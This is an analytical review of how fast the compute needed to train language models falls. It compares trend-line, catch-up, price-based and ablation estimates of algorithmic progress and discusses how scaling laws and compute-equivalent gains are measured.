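Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a recipe. There was enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, which means ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase in compute equals roughly eight months of progress.

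They then calculated Q for each leading model by subtracting k × ln T from its capability. Q rose by 0.297 a year. To offset that rise, ln T must fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year, halving every four to five months (a little under five), compared with every eight months in the study of text loss.

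The estimate is very sensitive to k, because k is the divisor in an exponent. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives a gain of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20×. Including the confidence intervals for each family, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried other ways of separating the effects of compute and methods. Estimating k from all models at once, instead of within families, raised it to 0.22 and lowered the gain to 2.7× a year. This k is probably too high, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the effect of methods to compute. Fitting release date and compute together in one regression gave a gain of 20× a year. These two estimates differ sevenfold despite using much the same data, which is a good reason not to treat 6× as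 precise.

All of these fits treat k as constant, which assumes that a better recipe helps small and large training runs equally. Ho and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to test this assumption. Cunningham and colleagues argue that such estimates are inaccurate when new methods help mainly at large scale.

The pace may also have changed during the period. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one change in slope to the capability of leading models. The best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's time horizons show a similar speed-up in 2024. But Ho and colleagues' test also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, so the test alone is weak evidence.

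### The catch-up estimate

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. Aaron Scher did the analysis as a researcher on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He estimated catch-up progress rather than frontier progress.

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He kept only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rated "Confident" or "Likely", and set a threshold at every fifth point on the index. For each threshold, he found the first model to reach it and then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these compute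 figures over time, and the slope gave the yearly reduction in compute.

| Index threshold | Models reaching it | Models setting a record | Period | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
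| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1× |

Scher then combined the twelve slopes into one number by taking a weighted average of their logarithms, which gave 57× a year, rounded to 60×. A weighted average of the yearly factors themselves would be about 3,600×, nearly all of it from the 30,000× at threshold 45. He chose the weights by judgement. He gave none to thresholds above 45, which few models had reached, and less to the lowest ones, because people now rarely build or test very weak models. The median of the twelve slopes is 16× a year, a halving time of about three months.

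The gap between 57× and 16× comes largely from threshold 45. Without it, and with the other weights unchanged, the mean would fall to about 25×. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week. Even with Grok 3 removed, the slope implies a reduction of more than 3,000× a year. The median is the safer summary because one extreme threshold barely moves it.

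Errors in the compute data matter more here than in an ordinary trend line. The trend uses only the lowest figure so far, so an estimate that is much too low enters it, while one that is much too high usually drops out. Scher's early versions gave about 200× a year because the entries for two models were wrong, and he corrected those by hand. When he repeated the analysis with every model that had a compute estimate, the weighted mean was 55× and the median 70×. With only the "Confident" estimates, they were 47× and 13×.

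Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, objected that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted mean of 44× and a median of 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but thought the drop from 57× to 44× was large for removing two models.

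Shah also thought the method was clearly unreliable because its answers range from about 1× to 30,000×, and far higher when it includes poor compute estimates. Scher replied that, given this spread, nobody should be confident in a particular number, but that most of the results are still well above the 3× he had previously believed. His overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

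Unknown compute also makes the rate harder to estimate. Scher left out OpenAI's o1, which would probably have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level, because no good estimate of its compute was available. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, the trend should start lower and fall less steeply. Shah would usually expect leaving out proprietary models to make measured progress too slow, except when it makes an inefficient model like Grok 3 the starting point.

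Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a nearly 13-fold reduction. He added that a forecast about this index would overstate catch-up progress as he defines it, because developers tune later models more to the tests.

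Ho and colleagues had already tried much the same method with capability bands 0.3 units wide. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and appeared in an appendix because the data were so thin. Scher found that reason unconvincing, since their main estimate gets k from only 12 models. Both complaints seem fair. Using more models doesn't help much if only a few of them set the records.

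### Why catch-up can outrun the frontier

The small language model DistilBERT is an example of a follower saving compute in a way that the leader could not. Its developers used distillation, training the model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, Google's BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, which is a gain of about 33-fold on a catch-up graph. But the 3 percent excludes the compute that Google spent on BERT, which had to exist first. Google could not have used distillation to build something better than BERT with BERT's budget, because there was no stronger model to imitate.

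Synthetic data is training material that an AI model writes. It can have a similar effect when a strong model writes it for a weaker one. Companies that follow also benefit from knowing what is possible. The first company to reach a capability spends money on ideas that fail, while a rival can go directly to the approach that worked, especially if someone has published it.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured progress both at a fixed score and at the best score. They used training compute, release period and developer to explain the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15 percent, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold. Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first period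 and GPT-4.5 had the best in the last, with nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Compute explained 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's.

Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5× a year measured between the periods' midpoints. The rest of the catch-up gain came from advantages of particular companies and models. Even after allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

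A catch-up rate is suitable for forecasting when a smaller company could train a copy of today's best model. If much of that rate comes from copying, it is too fast for forecasting when anyone will first reach a new capability.

### Estimates from prices

Reasoning models complicate any measure that counts only training compute, because they use more compute each time they answer. Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model came out 7.5 months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and was more capable. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, and Scher estimates that running the index cost about $38 with it, against $3.40 with the older model.

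Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They estimated how fast the cost of a fixed score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. The cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. For SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, they had only 13 data points and an interval from 0.7× to 32×, so the cost may not have fallen.

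Prices can also fall because companies accept smaller profits or buy better chips. To reduce the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that competing providers can't charge much more than the computing costs. Their costs fell 4.6× a year on the science questions and 4.7× on the mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues then divided by 1.43, on the assumption that hardware costs fall 30 percent a year, and got 3.2× and 3.3×. (The source they cite describes a 30 percent yearly rise in performance per dollar. That would mean dividing by 1.3, which gives about 3.5×.)

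The 3× figure depends heavily on keeping only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted cost for a given science score rose about 1.2× a year, and the cost for a given mathematics score fell only 1.9×. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers have other goals, such as speed. The rate also varies with performance level. Before any adjustment, cost fell 31× a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7× a year in the lowest.

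Price and training compute needn't fall at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to the square root of its training compute. On that assumption, a threefold drop in the cost of running a model of a given capability is consistent with a ninefold drop in the compute needed to train it, although this relationship can fail when models reason for longer.

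Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model at the time rose 3× to 18× a year. So a forecast that a capability will soon be cheap can be right even while the newest capability is getting more expensive. On the science questions, progress among the best-value models was about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant.

### What each figure measures

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What the gain reduces | What can distort it |
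|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on old text collections, 2012–2023 | about 3× | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss | Leaves out post-training |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× (1–50×) | Training compute at the capability frontier | Uncertain value of k |
| Ho and colleagues, capability bands | 10× (2–400×) | Training compute to match an earlier model | Few models in each band |
| Scher | 16× median, 57× mean | Training compute to match an earlier model | Distillation, test tuning, longer reasoning |
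| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5× | Training compute for a fixed MMLU-Pro score | Leaves out gains specific to one company |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3× | Cost of running an open model with a fixed score | Choice of best-value models |

These differences make it easy to quote the wrong number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year, but it cites a 2024 study, and researchers have since found faster rates with post-training included. Anson Ho, who worked on both the loss and the benchmark studies, guesses in an essay for Epoch AI that the full rate is about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. That is a reasonable central estimate for catch-up. For the frontier, the lower half of his interval seems more likely because Mertens and colleagues attribute much of the progress there to compute.

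### Tuned tests and missing compute

Benchmark scores can rise without a matching rise in ability if test questions contaminate the training data, as could happen with the old text collections, or if a developer trains a model specifically for the kinds of question on a test. Either would make later models look more efficient than they are. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which helps when developers report only their best scores but doesn't stop them from training for the test.

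Ho and colleagues looked for tuning by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with ones they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. They call it small, but with a k of 0.168 it corresponds to a factor of two in compute. If a bias of that size had built up over a single year, a true rate of 3× would look like 6×. A forecaster should be suspicious when a model does much better on well-known tests than on obscure or recent ones.

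Differences between developers are another source of error. Ho's statistical model of text loss treats every developer as equally good at any date, which is hard to believe given the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has worked with Ho on related questions, argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

The largest gap in the data is post-training compute, because most of the compute figures cover only pre-training. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10 percent for the great majority of his models, though he notes that Grok 4 used a lot. If developers use a growing share of their compute for post-training, a study that leaves it out will attribute the resulting gains to better methods. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning training improved some benchmark scores about as much as ten times the compute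 would have, but a single jump doesn't give a yearly rate. The only yearly figure for post-training on its list is Anthropic's 3×, which Anthropic calls an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for.

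## Testing one innovation at a time

An ablation experiment measures the effect of a single innovation by training models with and without it, whereas trend lines are based on models that differ in many ways. Researchers usually express the result as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the model without the innovation to match the model with it. A CEG of 1.5 means that the innovation has the same effect as 50 percent more training compute.

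### How to run the experiment

A careful ablation has six steps:

1. Choose a baseline recipe, and decide whether to add the innovation to it or remove it from it.
2. Tune the hyperparameters of both versions with the same budget. These are settings that the researcher picks before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters.
3. Train both versions on the same data with the same number of FLOP. Matching the number of steps isn't enough if the innovation changes the amount of work per step.
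4. Repeat each run with several random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of the data.
5. Train the baseline with several amounts of compute and fit a scaling law to its losses.
6. Use the law to find how much compute the baseline would need to reach the new version's loss, and divide by the compute that the new version used.

Unequal tuning is probably the easiest way to get a wrong result. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers (the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training), lists nine groups of settings that a researcher should tune in AdamW, the standard optimizer, before claiming to have beaten it. They include the learning rate, the length of the warm-up period in which it rises, and the batch size. Unequal tuning can also bias a test against a new method, since settings that suit AdamW may make the new method perform worse.

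*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 optimizers with a fair search over settings, and most of the claimed advantage over AdamW disappeared. Even the best alternatives gave modest speed-ups, which shrank to 1.1× for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings also changed during training, so stopping a comparison early can give the wrong winner.

### From a difference in loss to a factor of compute

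Suppose the baseline's loss follows the scaling law

L = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. With the same compute, the baseline reaches a loss of L₀ and the new version reaches L₁. The baseline would need some larger amount of compute, C′, to get down to L₁. Writing the law once for each loss and dividing one equation by the other cancels A and gives

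CEG = C′/C = ((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/a)

In language models a is small, so the exponent 1/a is large. If a is 0.1, the ratio of reducible losses is raised to the tenth power, and an innovation that lowers reducible loss by 2 percent has a CEG of (1/0.98)^10, or about 1.22. If the measured reduction is off by one percentage point, the true CEG could be 1.11 or 1.36, so a 1 percent error in reducible loss changes the CEG by about 10 percent. These numbers are realistic. Gundlach and colleagues found a to be 0.093 when they fitted a modern Transformer, which would give the 2 percent reduction a CEG of 1.24.

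Errors in total loss matter even more because the comparison depends only on the reducible loss, the part above E. With E at 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues use, a model with a loss of 5.3 has a reducible loss of 3.4. A 1 percent error in its total loss is a 1.6 percent error in its reducible loss, enough to move the CEG by about 17 percent. For a better model, with a loss of 2.9, the same 1 percent error would move the CEG by about a third.

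Variation between random seeds can produce errors of this size. If a recipe's reducible loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 percent, equivalent to a factor of 1.15 in compute. Averaging eight runs of each version would reduce that to 0.5 percent, or a factor of 1.05. More runs don't correct for poor tuning. If a badly tuned baseline has a reducible loss 3 percent too high, a useless innovation will appear to have a CEG of 1.34.

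Some researchers count how many steps each model takes to reach the same loss instead of fitting a scaling law. This takes less compute, but a model partway through training is a poor guide to what the baseline could do with that much compute, because a developer with a smaller budget would have chosen a smaller model and lowered the learning rate sooner.

The CEG can measure either the extra compute the baseline would need to match the new recipe or the compute the new recipe would save in matching the baseline. The two are equal only if the innovation helps equally at every scale. If it helps more at larger scales, the saving is smaller because it compares the recipes at a lower level of performance.

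### The origin of the measure

The name comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a study of techniques that developers apply after a model's main training. To compare improvements on benchmarks that use different units, the study converts them into equivalent amounts of training compute, because ten percentage points on a mathematics test is not the same gain as ten on a general knowledge test.

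They looked in published papers for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. If the larger model used 20 times as much training compute, the CEG on that benchmark was at least 20. Most of the enhancements they examined had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. The extra training typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training run.

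| Enhancement | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
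| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 to over 67 | 10% | 1× |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | none to over 3,900 | 0.31% | 1× |

The CEG doesn't include the cost of running the model. A developer who picks the best of 100 answers gets the same improvement as from a training run 26 times larger, but pays 200 times as much to answer each question.

Published results also make weak baselines. Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of step-by-step reasoning from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. It therefore performed worse than its compute should have allowed, which made it easier for the small model with the enhancement to match. When they repeated the estimate with Anthropic models, whose size and training data were probably better balanced, the CEG was only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks.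 On the eighth, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so the CEG was meaningless. Davidson and colleagues think the choice of benchmarks explains part of the difference between the two estimates, since the second set had less mathematics.

They had little confidence in any single number and recommended controlled experiments with one family of models and benchmarks chosen in advance. Their figures are still good evidence that cheap techniques can improve performance on particular tasks as much as a lot of extra compute would, but a forecaster shouldn't use them directly as a rate of progress.

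### Adding innovations to a small GPT-2

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether AI could keep improving if governments restricted access to advanced chips. They used the nanoGPT code to train small versions of GPT-2 in two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added innovations to a plain baseline and trained every model for 50,000 steps, though the larger model would have needed about 600,000 to converge.

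They tested five innovations. Layer normalization rescales the values inside the model to keep them in a workable range. Rotary embeddings give the model information about how far apart two tokens are. FlashAttention does the same attention calculation with fewer slow transfers of data to and from memory. Multi-query attention shares some of the stored data between parallel attention units, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

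To calculate the CEG, Sanderson and colleagues took the baseline's loss at step 50,000 and divided 50,000 by the number of steps the modified model needed to reach that loss. If the modified model never reached it, they used the modified model's best loss as the target.

| Change to the baseline | CEG at 50 million parameters | CEG at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
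| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three of these | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The FlashAttention result is a useful check on noise, because FlashAttention changes how the hardware carries out the calculation but not the calculation itself, so its CEG should be exactly 1. The measured CEG was 1.06 because the modified model reached the baseline's final loss about 3,000 steps early, which must be mostly chance. The scoring rule is also biased towards the modified model. If the baseline's loss happens to be slightly high at the last step, the baseline itself probably reached that loss earlier, and an identical copy probably would too.

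An error of 6 percent is too small to explain the gains from layer normalization and rotary embeddings, which are well above 1 at both sizes. But Sanderson and colleagues don't report repeating any runs with different random seeds, so this one accidental check is the best available indication of the noise.

The CEGs for multi-query and sparse attention at 110 million parameters are harder to accept. Both models ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), so they must have reached the baseline's loss within 50,000 steps. By the paper's rule, their CEGs should be at least 1, not 0.93 and 0.96. Sanderson and colleagues use these CEGs as evidence that some innovations only help at larger scale. If the losses are right, that evidence is stronger than they claim, particularly for sparse attention, but the error makes it hard to rely on either the losses or the CEGs.

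FlashAttention also shows that the CEG misses speedups that don't reduce the number of FLOP. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

### Removing innovations from a modern recipe

Gundlach and colleagues instead started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared how much compute the versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

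| Modern choice | Alternative | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function that transforms values inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary embeddings | Sinusoidal encodings, from the original Transformer | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each layer's main calculation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer | 1.67 |
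| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

A loss of 5.3 is very high, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200. Gundlach and colleagues compared the versions at this loss because it was the lowest that all of them could reach. Reaching it took around 10¹⁵ FLOP, billions of times less than a leading company uses.

They tuned the learning rate but not most of the other settings on the AdamW list, and they acknowledge that better settings could shrink some of the gaps. With stochastic gradient descent, for example, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer using a batch size over 128, so they used a small batch and other settings recommended by a study that had nearly closed the gap with Adam, AdamW's predecessor. They still measured a 1.67-fold gap. Like Sanderson and colleagues, they don't report repeating any runs with different random seeds.

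All the tested innovations together, including the move from an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues then used other people's results for three innovations that they couldn't easily test:

- Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, save up to 2×.
- Better datasets save up to about 3×.
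- Better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, save about 1.6×.

The three multiply to just under 10×, which brings the total to about 76×. The trend-line estimate for roughly the same period was 22,000×, which leaves a factor of about 290× unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues try to explain the rest with innovations that save more compute at larger scale.

The estimates from the literature are uncertain. Sanderson and colleagues, also using published results, put the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7× to 11×. The 11× comes from comparing the training hours of two complete models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used different chips and differ in many other ways. The 7× comes from a comparison at equal FLOP per token and is more credible. But even with 7× instead of 2×, the total at small scale would be only about 265×, so this disagreement doesn't affect the main conclusion.

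### Whether gains multiply

Researchers often combine separate CEGs by multiplying them. This works only if each innovation helps by the same factor regardless of what else is in the recipe. Otherwise, the result can be too high or too low, depending on how the innovations interact and whether the experimenter added or removed them.

Suppose two innovations fix the same problem. Each doubles efficiency alone, and together they give 2.2×. A researcher who adds them separately to an old recipe measures 2× for each, which multiply to 4×. A researcher who removes them separately from the new recipe measures only 1.1× for each, because the other innovation still fixes the problem. Those multiply to 1.2×.

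Now suppose that two innovations depend on each other, so that each alone gives 1.1× but both together give 2.5×. Adding them separately gives a product of 1.2×, while removing them separately gives 2.3× each and a product of 5.2×. A product larger than the true total suggests overlap if the researcher added the innovations, and mutual dependence if the researcher removed them.

Sanderson and colleagues tested innovations separately and together. The separate gains multiply to 3.65× in the smaller model, where the measured total was 3.48×, and to 1.92× in the larger one, where it was 1.80×. The researchers suggest that the innovations may reinforce each other, but these figures show slight overlap, if anything. Given the noise, simple multiplication fits about as well.

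Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations and got a very different result. Reverting the activation function, the normalization, the positional encoding and the learning-rate schedule separately implied a total effect of 3.55×, but reverting all four together had an effect of only 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car isn't built for it.

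The explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The 1.33× comes from scaling laws fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains seem to come from individual training curves. When Gundlach and colleagues calculated the joint effect from individual curves too, they got 2.7×, which is much closer to 3.55×. The remaining gap could come from small errors in four separate measurements.

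They also cite a larger example, in which the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern Transformer multiply to 21.7× but the combined gain is only 7.9×. This isn't independent evidence, because the 21.7× includes the same four innovations and the shortfall is about 2.7-fold in both cases.

A better experiment would train every combination. Four innovations make 16 combinations, and tuning and repeated seeds would add more runs. The researcher could then use Shapley values to divide the total gain among the innovations on a logarithmic scale. In the example with two innovations that need each other, each would get a gain of 1.58×, and the product would be the correct 2.5×. Training every combination is practical for a model of a few million parameters but not for a large one.

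### Which innovations get tested

Researchers tend to test innovations that have become standard, because those are known to matter. This is reasonable for explaining how current methods developed, but it overstates the benefit of a typical new idea. The retest of 11 optimizers is a better guide to how well a newly published method will perform in a fair test.

Other omissions make progress look too slow. Outside researchers can't test methods that companies keep secret. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to run at small scale because the system has to route tokens between the experts and balance their workload. Gundlach and colleagues add that some innovations mainly make training more stable, a benefit that a CEG measured on successful runs will largely miss. Multi-query attention barely changes the compute needed for training, but Sanderson and colleagues cite a result in which it made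 a model generate text 12 times as fast.

Estimates vary even for rotary embeddings, a widely tested innovation. Sanderson and colleagues measured gains of 1.87× and 1.35×, and had earlier estimated 1.7× from a published comparison of two models. Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.44× and cite another group's finding of 1.1× to 1.3×. Some of the variation may be real, since Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on the length of the passages. A single CEG of 1.4 is therefore evidence of a modest gain, but can't be relied on to the first decimal place.

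### Loss or skill

Loss is a practical outcome to measure in an ablation because it changes smoothly with compute and even a small model has a measurable loss. But it is comparable only between models with the same tokenizer and test text, and it misses most of what post-training adds.

When an enhancement is measured by a benchmark score, its CEG depends heavily on how fast the score rises with compute. Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points, g, so an enhancement that adds s points has a CEG of 10^(s/g). In one case, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with about ten times the compute, added 15 points on a question-answering benchmark. A program that lets a model search through possible actions added 39 points, so its CEG was 10^(39/15), or about 400. They based g on only two models and call the estimate very uncertain.

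If compute barely improves a score, g is close to zero and almost any enhancement will have a very large CEG. The further training on scientific text had an estimated CEG of 5 on a set of school mathematics problems and 1,700 on a harder set. The estimate for the harder set rose to 1.2 million when the model also gave its most common answer out of many attempts. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible and used more cautious bounds in their summary. For tasks that a plain language model can't do, such as browsing the web, the CEG is undefined because no amount of extra training compute would match the enhancement.

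An innovation's CEG also depends on which skill is measured. Training on human instructions and preferences had a CEG above 3,900 when people judged how well the model followed instructions, which is what the training aimed to improve, but it had no effect on many standard language benchmarks. A forecast about a particular ability therefore needs a CEG for that ability, or at least for a benchmark close to it.

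In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, Eli and Joel tried to estimate a trend over time from such figures. They got only very rough rates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. Their priorities for new experiments were to test how well different enhancements combine and to measure performance directly on the dangerous capabilities of interest, without converting it into an equivalent amount of compute.

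## Repeating the test at several training sizes

An ablation at one training size measures an innovation's value only at that size. Most of the experiments in the last section used between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the largest training runs now use 10²⁶ or more. A method that reduces the compute needed by 1.4× in a small run might reduce it by 1.4× in a large one, or by 14×, or not at all. To find out, researchers repeat the comparison at several sizes and fit a scaling law to each version.

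### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose the old and new methods both follow the scaling law L = E + A × C^(−a), with the same irreducible loss E. If the innovation lowers A and leaves the exponent a unchanged, its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every training size. If it raises a, loss falls faster as compute grows, so the gain is larger in larger runs.

For example, suppose the old method has an exponent of 0.08, the new one has 0.10, and they reach the same loss with compute C₀. With some larger amount C, the new method multiplies reducible loss by (C/C₀)^(−0.10). The old method needs a larger amount, C′, to do as well:

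(C′/C₀)^(−0.08) = (C/C₀)^(−0.10)

so C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^1.25. Dividing both sides by C/C₀ gives

CEG = C′/C = (C/C₀)^0.25

| Compute, relative to C₀ | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | 0.1× |
| Equal | 1× |
| Ten thousand times | 10× |
| A hundred million times | 100× |

In general, the power is the new exponent divided by the old one, minus 1. As the first row shows, researchers with small budgets who tested this method at a ten-thousandth of C₀ would find it ten times worse than the old one and would probably abandon it.

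The choice between the two versions of the CEG also matters more here. If the gain is measured as how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old one, it is (C/C₀)^0.2, or 40× in the last row instead of 100×.

### LSTMs against Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on modern Transformers, "Retro" Transformers with four newer components replaced with older ones, and LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models trained on the same web text with the same tokenizer.

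For each type, they took the lowest loss that any size reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

| Model | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

Dividing 0.093 by 0.067 and subtracting 1 gives an exponent of 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times as large. The advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute developers typically used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77×.

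Other evidence supports this. Sanderson and colleagues found that earlier translation systems had used 23 and 52 times as much compute as the original Transformer to score about as well. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers had a steeper scaling law than LSTMs. But several earlier studies found that changing the architecture or optimizer barely affected the scaling law's exponent.

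The later Transformer improvements barely changed the exponent. The gap between 0.093 and 0.089 would add a factor of about 2.3 over eight orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the LSTM result. Transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent had nearly the same slope as those trained with AdamW, but trained less stably.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the four later components together at several sizes, not one by one, so if one component raised the exponent and another lowered it, the two effects would cancel out. Some gains may well shrink with size. The three innovations that Sanderson and colleagues classed as independent of compute gave about half as large a combined gain in the larger of their two models as in the smaller one, though the larger model was probably further from finished when training stopped.

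### A gain that small runs miss

The second scale-dependent innovation was a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling law, named after their model Chinchilla, the same developer would train a model about 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as much data.

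Gundlach and colleagues trained no models for this comparison. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' law is correct, calculated the loss that a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, and worked out how much compute the better split would save. Their formula gives these gains:

| Training compute | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.9× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
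| 10²³ FLOP | 7× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |

The gain is negligible at around 10¹⁹ FLOP because the two rules nearly agree there. With more compute, Kaplan's rule produces models that are too large for their training data. The historical gain is uncertain because nobody knows which rule the developers of many older models followed.

Kaplan's rule was itself based on scaling experiments. Later researchers traced its error partly to the models being small, and partly to leaving some parameters out of the count and using the same warm-up length for every run. Even a careful experiment at several sizes can give the wrong exponent, and the error may only become expensive years later.

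### How much of the historical gain this explains

Small-scale gains left a factor of about 290 unexplained in the 22,000-fold total for language models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute that notable models used in 2023 to see how much of that gap larger training runs could explain. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's rule gave 352×, and the better split of compute gave another 3.7×. Everything else they included, mainly mixture-of-experts models, gave about 2.6×. The total is 3,360×, and the first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

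This leaves a factor of about 6.5 between their total and 22,000. Better datasets and tokenizers could account for most of that gap, but Gundlach and colleagues left them out of the total because the estimates were too uncertain.

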